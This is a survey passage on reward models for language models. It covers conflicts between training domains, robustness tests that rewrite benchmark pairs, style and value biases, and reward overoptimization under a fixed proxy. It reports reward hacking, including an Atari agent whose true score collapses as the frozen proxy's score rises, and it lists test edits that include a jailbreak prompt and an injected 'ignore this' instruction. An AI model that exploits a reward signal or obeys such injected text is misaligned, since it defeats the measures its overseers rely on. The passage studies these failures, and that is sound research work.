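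Adding safety data brought safety up by almost 20 points but cost the jointly trained model three points in mathematics. Su and colleagues explain such losses by a conflict between training updates. Let L be the loss in a domain, g the gradient of that loss, λ the weight of the domain and η the learning rate. One joint update changes the loss in domain e by approximately

−η [ λₑ‖gₑ‖² + Σ λ_d ⟨gₑ, g_d⟩ ]

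where the sum runs over the other domains d. The first term always lowers the loss. Each inner product ⟨gₑ, g_d⟩ is positive if the two domains pull the network's weights in similar directions and negative if they pull against each other. If the negative terms are large enough, the update makes the model worse in domain e while improving it overall.

This mechanism is plausible, but Su and colleagues infer it from the accuracies instead of measuring the gradients. The three-point loss in mathematics is also no larger than the difference in the same table between the mathematics specialist and the model in the third row, two models trained on mathematics alone by reinforcement learning. One of the four mathematics test sets has only 90 questions, so four answers there move the average by more than a point. The loss in mathematics could therefore depend partly on details of the training run,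 but the 20-point gain in safety is far too large to explain this way.

RM-OPD first trains a specialist for each domain. A single student model then writes critiques, and the specialist for the relevant domain assesses every token of each critique. The learning signal for a token is

log q(token) − log p(token)

where q is the specialist's probability for the token and p the student's. The student writes tokens more often when the specialist finds them likelier than the student does. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives much less information, because it rewards only the verdict, and a model that picks one of two responses for a bad reason will still be right about half the time. In one of the paper's examples, the jointly trained model chose a wrong solution that had factored r² + rs + s² as (r + s)², and praised it for being concise. The RM-OPD model multiplied out the brackets and found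 the mistake.

With RM-OPD, the loss in mathematics shrank from three points to one. Some of the improvement came from giving the domains equal weight. Critiques of mathematics are long and made up 63% of all tokens, so they had dominated the average update. Equal weighting raised code by 3.4 points and safety by 2.5, and left mathematics practically unchanged. An apparent conflict between standards can therefore be partly due to how much training each domain receives.

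Across 16 test sets in the three domains, RM-OPD averaged 76.1%, compared with 72.7% for joint reinforcement learning. With a different base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the averages were 75.4% and 71.5%. RM-OPD scored one point above the specialists' average with the first base model and two points below it with the second, where it also trailed joint reinforcement learning by 0.3 points on one code test. Su and colleagues tested only models of this size and point out that the student copies a specialist's confident errors.

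### Chat and writing without training on either

Su and colleagues also tested the three-domain models on tasks for which they had no training pairs. On a chat test, RM-OPD scored 61.0%, the untrained base model 59.4% and the jointly trained model 58.1%. Training on about 74,000 preference pairs from other domains therefore improved the judging of chat by 1.6 points with RM-OPD and worsened it by 1.3 points with joint training, the usual method. Transfer was much weaker than from mathematics to code. This agrees with Wen and colleagues' finding that a reward model's accuracy in one domain is weak evidence of its usefulness in another.

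The results for creative writing depended on the form of the test. When the reward model had to prefer the best response to every other candidate, RM-OPD scored 52.3%, beating joint training by 5.3 points. On single pairs, RM-OPD trailed joint training by 2.8 points (65.0% against 67.7%). For professional writing, Su and colleagues report only the test with several candidates, where RM-OPD led by 6.8 points.

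A judge can order most pairs correctly and still often fail to rank the best response first, so the two versions may favour different models. But the reversal makes it hard to say which method transfers better to writing. Creative writing also has no equivalent of a correct final answer or a passing program, and none of the three training domains would teach a model what readers enjoy.

### Answers that depend on outside facts

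The missing-knowledge problem is clearest in long factual answers. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, built preference pairs from Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical texts. They had a language model write a question about a document and then answer it twice, once with the document and once without. They labelled the answer written with the document as better. Their own reward model, OpenReward, can call external tools to gather evidence before it decides. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

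| Judge | Wikipedia | Scientific | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 45.2 | 55.4 | 47.7 |
| RM-R1, 7 billion parameters | 55.4 | 54.8 | 52.3 |
| RM-R1 after training on these kinds of pairs | 66.0 | 73.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0 | 48.2 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o with tools | 76.4 | 58.6 | 53.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 75.0 | 46.0 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with tools | 77.0 | 48.0 | 34.0 |
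| OpenReward, 7 billion parameters, with tools | 93.0 | 90.0 | 91.0 |

The two existing reward models in the first rows score close to chance in every column. Hu and colleagues attribute this to missing knowledge, and GPT-4o's improvement with tools supports this explanation. The medical results fit it less well. A judge without relevant knowledge should be right about half the time, but DeepSeek-V3.1 was right on only a third of 1,000 medical pairs. It must have preferred some property of the answers written without the document, and tools hardly changed that preference. Perhaps those answers were smoother or more general. Some labels may also have been wrong, because access to one document does not guarantee a better answer to a medical question.

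Training RM-R1 on 27,000 of these pairs raised its average from 54% to 68% without any tools. The pairs were about other documents, so they are unlikely to have supplied the facts needed for the test questions. The model more likely learned to recognise an answer that draws on a source, perhaps by its specific details. Relying on such details helps on this test, but an answer with invented details might also pass. OpenReward's average of 91% suggests that evidence helps a great deal once a model has learned to use it. However, its tools may have found the documents that the better answers were based on, which would make the test easier than checking an answer whose source is unknown.

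OpenReward was also competitive on more general tests. It scored 77.7% on RewardBench, where RM-R1 scored 68.3% in the same evaluation. This comparison is doubtful, because Su and colleagues measured RM-R1 at between 81% and 89% on the safety, mathematics and code parts of that benchmark.

### Telling three causes of failure apart

When a reward model's accuracy falls after a change of task, the standard of quality may have changed, in which case the developer would need to state the new standard. If the base model lacks the knowledge or skill to judge the new task, the developer would need to choose a better one or provide evidence. The reward model may also have relied on a cue that no longer correlates with quality, and that cue would need to be removed from the training data.

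Training the same base model on the new task tests whether it lacks the ability, and Clymer and colleagues did this to find T. Su and colleagues' specialists allow a similar comparison. On the mathematics part of RM-Bench, another test of reward models, the specialist built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 65.2% and the one built on DeepSeek's version of Qwen scored 90.3%, after training on the same 25,000 mathematics pairs. The jointly trained Qwen2.5 model scored 62.7%, only 2.5 points below the specialist with the same base model. Most of its 27.6-point gap to the DeepSeek specialist therefore comes from the base model rather than from combining domains.

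To test whether missing facts cause a judge's errors, researchers can give it the relevant evidence and leave everything else unchanged. Hu and colleagues did this for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. On medical answers, GPT-4o gained 9.4 points and DeepSeek-V3.1 gained one, so a lack of evidence was at most a small part of DeepSeek-V3.1's problem, unless it used the tools badly.

A change of standard is harder to detect, because a reward model that applies the old standard perfectly will score poorly under the new one. The most direct check would be for people to label the new pairs twice, once by each standard. If the reward model's choices match the old-standard labels and not the new ones, it has transferred what it learned. A cheaper check, for a generative reward model, is to write the new standard into its prompt. Su and colleagues did something close to this during training, giving the specialists,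 but not the student, written criteria for each domain, for example that refusing a harmless request is a real failure. The student's accuracy rose by 1.7 points overall, and most in safety. We would expect this if the standard for safety was the hardest to infer from examples, but the critiques also grew from about 3,500 to 4,400 tokens, and the additional checking may have helped by itself.

If researchers reverse a cue but keep the standard the same, a reward model that lacks the ability will score near 50%, and one that relies on the cue will score below 50%. The prompts offering $100 do this, because the instruction still determines the right answer and only what a plausible person would do has changed. Scores below 50% are less conclusive when the standard may also have changed, as with the medical answers. A reward model that has correctly learned to prefer clear general explanations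 would do badly there without having learned any cue.

These distinctions also apply to Razin and colleagues' chat-trained models. The implicit models did much better on RewardBench mathematics, so a lack of ability in the base models cannot fully explain why the explicit ones failed there. The standard had also changed from general helpfulness to correctness, and the pairs contain the formatting cue. Training the explicit models on a few hundred mathematics pairs with identical formatting would show whether they could judge correctness. Testing the original models on the same reformatted pairs would show whether the implicit models' advantage depended on the format.

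## The same answer rewritten: tests that hold meaning fixed

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) ran a similar reformatting test on different models from those Razin and colleagues trained. Zhaofeng Wu, who had also led the experiment with summaries in six languages, worked only in English this time. His group rewrote the pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. If a reward model orders a pair correctly before the edit and incorrectly after it, either the edit made the text hard to read or the first score depended on something other than quality.

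### Twenty-eight edits to the same pairs

Nine of the edits are controlled: a fixed template adds or alters text without changing the meaning. Ten are naturalistic and imitate noise from real use, such as typing errors or faulty speech recognition, so the meaning can shift slightly. The other nine target mathematics, code or safety. Most edits apply equally to both responses. Quotation marks around an answer may make it look worse, but if both answers have them, their ranking should stay the same.

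The researchers tested seven classifiers and three generative reward models, all near the top of the RewardBench ranking in December 2024. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of them lost. A minus sign marks a gain.

| Kind | Edit | Skywork-Llama 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork-Gemma 27B | Skywork-Critic 70B (generative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Ten quotation marks on each side | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
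| Controlled | Empty phrases such as "and true is true" added | 7 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Controlled | Better response shown before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 9 | 9 | 15 | 14 |
| Controlled | Prompt in a letter cipher (Rot-13) | 25 | 25 | 19 | 9 |
| Naturalistic | Typing errors | 4 | 7 | 17 | 2 |
| Naturalistic | Paraphrase | 16 | 8 | 15 | 10 |
| Naturalistic | Translation into Spanish and back, five times | 15 | 14 | 13 | 13 |
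| Naturalistic | Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 32 | 35 | 20 | 32 |
| Targeted | Answer formats exchanged in mathematics | 23 | −1 | 19 | 15 |
| Targeted | Comment "bad" on both programs | 0 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Targeted | Comment "bad" on the correct program, "good" on the faulty one | 71 | 40 | 41 | 57 |
| Targeted | One jailbreak prompt, which urges the model to drop its rules | 1 | 55 | 14 | 3 |

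Averaged over all ten models, five of the nine controlled edits lower accuracy by less than two points. The largest drops come from adding comments to code, which does not change what the program does. When every line of the correct program ends in the comment "bad" and every line of the faulty one in "good", average accuracy falls from 91% to 32%. When both programs carry the comment "bad", the average drop is only two points, so the drop comes from the contrast between the comments, not their presence.

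The cipher tests something different because it hides the prompt but leaves the responses readable. A reward model that cannot decode the prompt has to judge the responses without it, so we would expect its accuracy to fall towards 50%. One eight-billion-parameter model instead fell from 92% to 28%, which means that it consistently preferred some property of the worse responses once it could no longer relate them to a question.

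In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, a typeset box marks the correct solution. Exchanging the answer formats tests whether reward models rely on that box. Average accuracy over the ten models fell from 89% to 79% after the exchange. A network that only detected the box would have fallen to about 11%, so most correct orderings did not depend on the box. The loss ranged from none for InternLM2 to 23 points for Skywork-Llama. The 79% is not purely a measure of correctness, because other differences in style can remain. In the paper's example, the correct solution still uses aligned equations after the exchange, and the incorrect one is still written in a chatty first person. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) acknowledges the box problem but still uses the benchmark because it is so common.

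Some edits also raised accuracy. One classifier ordered 70% of the original code pairs correctly, and 91% after the comment "bad" was added to both programs. The comment does not indicate which program works, so the gain is as much a sign of instability as a loss would be. The classifier that was most accurate on the original pairs also lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found similar instability in models that score recorded actions from images. Rewording the task often changed the verdicts of general-purpose models, even large ones, while dedicated reward models were more consistent. Some models were accurate on average but inconsistent, and others were consistently wrong.

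### Training for equal scores on paraphrases

To make reward models less sensitive to wording, Wu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase every response in their training data. These data give each response y a numerical rating s instead of comparing it with another. The new reward model minimised the average of

(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

where ỹ is the paraphrase and α, which they set to 10, is the price of scoring the two versions differently. The first term is ordinary training. The table compares the resulting accuracies with those of a model trained on the first term alone.

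| Part of RewardBench | Ordinary training, original pairs | Ordinary training, edited pairs | Paraphrase training, original pairs | Paraphrase training, edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The claim that the method halves the degradation is based on hard chat, where the drop in accuracy shrank from 16.6 to 8.7 points. About half of that improvement comes from lower accuracy on the original pairs. Accuracy on edited pairs is the better measure, and it rose by three to four points in every category except safety, where it fell by two. Adding the paraphrases as extra training examples with the same rating, without the second term, helped less.

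The benefit extended to edits that have little to do with paraphrasing, such as code comments and ciphers. The loss on paraphrases barely changed in hard chat (6.6 to 6.4 points) and grew slightly in reasoning (4.9 to 5.5). The penalty may therefore work more by making scores less sensitive to the text in general than by teaching the model which sentences mean the same thing.

Wu and colleagues also used the scores to choose the best of 64 responses, and fine-tuned a policy on responses chosen this way. A language-model judge preferred the responses obtained with the paraphrase-trained reward model to those obtained with the ordinary one in up to 59% of comparisons. Among pairs of nearly equal length, the win rates were 58%, 57% and 52% in three settings. Each setting had only 100 to 250 such comparisons, so the 52% is indistinguishable from a tie. No human readers checked the results, and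 the judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, had also generated the training paraphrases, so it may have favoured a reward model that had learned to accept its phrasing.

### Correct content against elaborate style

The edits in *reWordBench* usually preserve any difference in style between the two responses. *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies correctness and style separately. It has one correct and one incorrect response for each of about 1,300 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety. GPT-4o wrote both responses in most cases, so a reward model could not succeed by recognising the stronger author. For chat, the researchers had GPT-4o insert factual errors, which people then checked. For code and mathematics, they sampled several solutions and used tests or known answers to find a right and a wrong one.

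GPT-4o then produced three versions of each response: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with headings, lists and other Markdown formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Easy accuracy covers the three comparisons where the correct response is more elaborate, normal accuracy the three where the styles match, and hard accuracy the three where the incorrect response is more elaborate.

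The leading model in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones, which is worse than random guessing. Its accuracy on hard comparisons was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, where an incorrect solution is of little use.

Low hard accuracy in chat is more ambiguous. The short answers average 40 tokens and the detailed ones 350 to 490. A person asked which answer is more helpful might reasonably choose a long explanation with one mistake over a single correct sentence. Part of the drop could therefore reflect a standard of helpfulness that includes more than correctness.

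A rough calculation separates the ability to recognise errors from the attraction of style. Assume that the gap between the two scores varies normally with a standard deviation of 1, that correctness adds c to the average gap and that a more elaborate style adds s. With Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution below z, the three accuracies are

normal = Φ(c), easy = Φ(c + s), hard = Φ(c − s)

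In the table, c comes from normal accuracy and s is half the distance between the easy and hard values. The newer results are from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which trained several base models on 26 million filtered preference pairs. The last two rows come from an experiment on reweighting training data.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Correctness c | Style s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
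| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 1.07 | 0.44 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 1.64 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

Style affected the 2024 model's scores about as much as correctness did. The best regular V2 model scores 86.5% on hard comparisons, and an experimental version trained on more data scores 93.5%, so the finding that leading reward models fall below chance is out of date. Most of the improvement comes from recognising errors better, which raises c. If c had risen to 1.64 while s stayed at 0.66, hard accuracy would still have reached about 84%. If only s had fallen, hard accuracy would have been about 61%. The base model matters as well, since the two eight-billion-parameter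 V2 models were trained on the same data but differ by 16 points on hard comparisons.

The reweighting experiment had the opposite effect. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) looked for the training pairs that cause the style bias. They sampled many slightly different versions of a trained reward model and recorded each version's loss on every training pair and on the easy, normal and hard comparisons. If versions with lower loss on a pair also tend to have lower loss on the hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight in training should improve hard accuracy. They weighted every pair on this basis and trained the model again.

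Hard accuracy rose by 14 points and easy accuracy fell by the same amount. In the table, s shrinks by two thirds and c hardly changes, so the model gave less weight to style without becoming better at finding errors. The gain on RM-Bench is unsurprising because the weights were tuned to that benchmark, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points. Still, the experiment shows that the existing preference pairs can support either a strong or a weak style bias. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that the longer response wins only 56 to 63% of comparisons in open preference data, an imbalance that reward models then exaggerate.

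### Hard accuracy and the style of trained policies

Liu and colleagues also asked whether a reward model with low hard accuracy produces a policy that relies on style. They took four reward models trained on different datasets of 60,000 pairs and the four policies that others had trained against them with PPO. They measured each policy's style bias by how much its score on a chat test fell after a statistical correction for length and formatting. Reward models with higher hard accuracy in chat had produced less biased policies.

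We would expect this if policies learn the reward model's style preference, but four policies are too few to establish that they do, and the datasets differ in many other ways that could affect both numbers.

Liu and colleagues then compared scores on their benchmark with the policies' results in mathematics, code and safety. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench. These values imply about twelve data points, so the same four policies must appear several times, and the p-value understates the uncertainty. They also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, because programs tend to share one format. Such choices make it easier to find a correlation.

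### Biases measured inside the network

A newer reward model may penalise length instead of rewarding it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) generated a concise correct solution, a padded version of it and an incorrect solution for grade-school mathematics problems. An older reward model preferred the padded solutions. Several newer ones, including the Llama model from the V2 series, made more mistakes when the correct solution was padded. Yet the Llama model does better in RM-Bench when the correct response is the more elaborate one. The results may differ because RM-Bench adds detail and formatting, while padding only makes the same solution longer.

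Fein and colleagues also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, which lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6% across five reward models. The models' preference for direct answers led them to choose a confident wrong answer over a hedged correct one. That preference would be reasonable if both answers were correct.

To find the source of such a bias, they took the network's final hidden states for hedged answers and for the same answers without the hedge, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction p. They then removed it from every hidden state h before the last layer computed the score:

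h′ = h − (p · h) p

The edited models penalised hedging much less, and their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. Removing a length direction in the same way lowered accuracy only to 69.3%. The models can therefore largely do without the part of the hidden state that these biases occupy. The method did not work for a tendency to side with the user, because removing that direction reduced agreement with users who were right as well as with those who were wrong.

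Other biases predate the preference data. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten leading reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama 3 scored about 128,000 answers each, and those built on Gemma 2 scored about 256,000. Frequent tokens tended to score too highly, which resembles the preference for predictable text that Clymer and colleagues found.

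*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) extended the search to 54 prompts and used word lists from psychology. Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The difference was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Among their ten highest-ranked answers, Gemma-based models had on average five relationship words and no achievement words, while Llama-based models had 3.7 and 2.3. The original language models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words.

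To rule out differences in training, the researchers trained reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model on identical preference pairs. With 77,000 pairs, the gap between them narrowed during the first third of training and then held steady. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs, and even then a gap remained between Qwen and the other two families.

Where the preference data don't cover a comparison, the reward model's scores seem to follow the base model's tendencies. Few preference pairs bear on whether "freedom" is a better answer than "love", and neither abstract quality nor a cue in the data explains this result. One-word answers may exaggerate the effect, because a longer response gives the reward model more to judge.

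### Why translation can do less harm than a comment

In the summary experiment, a reward model trained in another language produced about the same average win rate as one trained in the target language, although the two languages share few words. But adding a comment to a program can reverse the scores. These results look contradictory if we measure an edit by how many tokens it changes.

The contradiction comes partly from comparing win rates after translation with accuracy after an edit. Translation lowers accuracy too, and it did so more than paraphrasing for Razin and colleagues' chat-trained explicit models. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more for their implicit models, which should be the most sensitive to changed tokens, so the number of changed tokens poorly predicts how much accuracy falls.

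Whether an edit treats both responses alike explains much more. Translation preserves many cues, such as the differences in length that predicted preferences so well in multilingual dialogue, whereas the most harmful edits make a cue favor the worse response. The code comments are the best evidence. The same kind of comment lowers accuracy by two points when both programs are labeled "bad" and by 59 when the labels contradict the truth. Similarly, the 2024 model's accuracy on RM-Bench falls by 28 points when the incorrect response becomes the more elaborate one.

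This does not explain the effect of look-alike letters, which replace characters in both responses and still lower the scores of the four models in the table by 20 to 35 points. The text looks normal to a person, but the substitutes are stored as different characters, which break familiar words into unusual tokens. A multilingual base model was trained on a great deal of Spanish and presumably very little English with Cyrillic letters in it. The drop may therefore depend on how unfamiliar the text is to the network. The weaker transfer to languages with little text fits this explanation, but none of these experiments measured unfamiliarity directly.

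Some of the 13 to 15 points lost after repeated translation into Spanish and back may reflect changed meaning rather than a reward model's dependence on wording. The five rounds involved ten machine translations, and the researchers required only moderate similarity to the original.

Wu and colleagues suggest that leading reward models have overfitted to the benchmark, so any departure from its usual wording lowers their scores. Overfitting may contribute, but it cannot be the whole cause. An ordinary reward model that they trained on a general chat dataset, and did not build to rank on the benchmark, lost between 9 and 21 points under the same edits.

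## A policy trained against a fixed reward model

Researchers designed the edits in *reWordBench* and applied them whether they raised or lowered the reward model's scores. Reinforcement learning also changes responses, but it reinforces only the changes that raise the score.

Leike and colleagues (2018) illustrated the danger with a result from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained reward models on comparisons between clips of Atari play, each about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program made the comparisons using the true game score. Normally, the program kept comparing clips of the latest play by the agent (the policy that plays the game), so the reward model kept learning alongside it. The researchers then froze the finished reward model from the best run and trained a new agent against it from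 scratch. The reward model's predicted score rose, while the actual game score plummeted. Leike and colleagues recommended continuing feedback during training, since nobody can correct a loophole in a frozen reward model.

### Rewards that cannot train a new agent

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied when such failures occur. They trained one agent together with the reward model and called it the sampler, because its behaviour supplied the clips for comparison. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a second agent, the relearner, starting from random behaviour. A reward model that had captured the task should be able to train both.

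In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparisons, from one million steps in total to eight million, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. More training produced better samplers but worse relearners. With eight million steps, nearly all the clips showed good running, while the clips from shorter runs covered bad, mediocre and good running. The researchers suggest that the reward model from the longest run therefore learned little about the transition from bad running to good, which a new agent has to go through.

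Relearning failed in another way in a smaller experiment, where an agent in a grid of two rooms joined by a doorway earned reward for staying in the inner room. The sampler rarely visited the outer room, so the data hardly constrained the scores there, and some reward models gave a few outer squares very high scores by accident. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, and almost as many did much worse. When the researchers averaged the scores of five reward models, the accidental peaks shrank and every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers' results hardly changed, so testing only the samplers would not have revealed the problem.

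Both environments are very simple, and longer sampler training did no significant harm in the small grid worlds. The HalfCheetah failure also differs from the usual case for language models. A new robot controller starts much worse than the behaviour in the data, whereas a language model usually starts as the policy that generated the training responses, or a similar one, and moves away from those responses as its scores rise.

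### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the quality of a policy's responses changes as it is optimised against a fixed reward model. Asking people to judge responses at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model instead, which OpenAI had built for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of them. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded the gold reward at each stage.

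They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold reward followed these formulas, with different values of a and b for each method and each proxy:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

R is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores and is zero for the starting policy. The coefficient a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results from up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then used it to accurately predict the results for up to 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen.

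To see how the first formula works, take a = 1 and b = 0.1. These values are illustrative.

| Distance d | KL divergence | Gold reward | Gain per further unit of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | +0.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.40 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.50 | 0 |
| 6.5 | 42.25 | 2.28 | −0.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | −1.0 |

The gold reward peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and returns to zero when d is 10, where the policy is no better than at the start. Best-of-n could not reach this peak in practice, because a KL divergence of 25 would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. With a larger b of 0.25, the gold reward peaks much sooner, at d = 2, and reaches only 1. Best-of-n gets there with about 150 samples per prompt.

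The second formula falls more gently after its peak, which is at d = exp(a/b − 1). It returns to zero at 2.7 times the peak distance, compared with twice for the first formula. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the second formula cannot be right very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Reinforcement learning also needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward and to pass the peak. KL divergence therefore cannot be used to compare how hard two methods have optimised. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak. A small KL divergence can also mean that training stopped before the peak, which may be why Wu and colleagues saw no overoptimisation in their multilingual summaries.

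### Why noise alone cannot make the gold reward fall

Gao and colleagues used a simple model to narrow down the cause. Suppose that the proxy's score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and that both have a normal distribution with mean zero. Among responses with proxy score s, the average gold reward is then

s × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, the gold reward still rises whenever the proxy's score does, but only half as much. In the experiments, the gold reward eventually fell, so the proxies' errors cannot have been only noise of this kind.

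A cue with a constant linear relation to quality could not cause the fall either. If the correlation stayed at 0.8, as in the top row of the earlier cue example, more samples would only increase the gain. Quality can fall only if the relation between cue and quality changes as the policy moves.

For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length. The policy then writes longer answers than any in the data, and at some point the extra text stops helping. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies write very long answers in other experiments, even when people would have preferred short ones. They expect failures outside the training data to explain most of b, and noise to explain the gap between a and the proxy's own rate of increase.

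The slopes in the last column of the table pass through 0.8, 0.2 and −0.3, like the correlations in the cue example. Although slopes and correlations are different measures, training can weaken a cue much as switching to another policy did in that example.

### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

Policies trained against larger proxies reached higher gold rewards, which then declined more slowly. For reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for every proxy size and only b fell as the proxy grew, so the advantage of larger proxies appeared mainly after the policy had moved some distance from its starting point and could easily go unnoticed in a short training run.

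More comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Using four times as much data improved the gold reward substantially, while repeating the same data four times did not improve it. There was also weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs were equally robust, whether they reached that loss with a larger model or more data.

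The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. A policy with six billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level. However, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. They tested only these two sizes, and all their models were from the GPT-3 family, so the results do not cover policies from other families.

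The usual KL penalty acted like early stopping. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not raise the gold reward at a given KL distance from that point. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They did not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, every response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and the policy may use M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K. If every response is a possible answer to every prompt, the average gain in quality is at most

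σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2M)))

The data limit the gain to 4.45σ with 10,000 comparisons and 5.16σ with 300,000, so thirty times as much data raises the ceiling by only 16%. The formula also suggests how far to let a policy move, since a KL divergence much above log(1 + 2M) cannot raise the ceiling and risks overoptimisation. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The prediction explained 97 to 99% of the variation and fitted better than the alternatives they tried.

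The theory omits generalisation from features, which is important for transfer. In the theory, a response that appears in no comparison has average expected quality, whatever it contains, so the comparisons provide no information about new responses with similar features. Real reward models do generalise from features, correctly or not. The bound also levels off where Gao and colleagues' curves fall, because it describes the best possible use of the data, not the effect of a mistaken proxy on a policy.

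### Reweighting the old judgements

If the trouble is that the policy has left the reward model's training data, fresh judgements of its current responses are the obvious remedy. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Dividing a reinforcement learning run of length d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, then changes the final gold reward to

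R = d(a − b log d + b log k)

Under these assumptions, going from one round to two adds as much as going from eight to sixteen. The formula must fail when the rounds become very short, and they did not test it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, also describes retraining on fresh feedback as slowing overoptimisation, with smaller gains each time.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to avoid the cost of new judgements by giving the old ones different weights. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over pairs that the starting policy wrote. The reward model will score the current policy's responses, so the average should be over pairs that this policy would write. Statisticians convert one average into the other by importance weighting. For responses A and B to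 a prompt x, the weight is

w = π(A|x) π(B|x) / (π₀(A|x) π₀(B|x))

where π is the current policy and π₀ the one that wrote the pair. If the current policy is ten times as likely to write A and half as likely to write B, the pair counts five times. The rater's judgement stays as it was.

The weights matter because a reward model cannot represent human judgement perfectly. For example, a reward model might only be able to fit a straight line to length. If people prefer longer answers only up to 300 words, a dataset of mostly short answers will give the line an upward slope. If the policy then writes 500-word answers, the weights emphasise the few long answers in the data, and the slope can turn downward. More data from the starting policy would only make the estimate of the original upward slope more precise. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, another 2026 paper,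 starts from the same connection between policy training and importance weighting.

Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model after every 100,000 responses, always on the original pairs. They also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the first one. An eight-billion-parameter Skywork model served as the gold reward. The table shows how often it scored the policy's responses higher than the reference responses in each dataset.

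| Task and policy | Starting policy | Ordinary training | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
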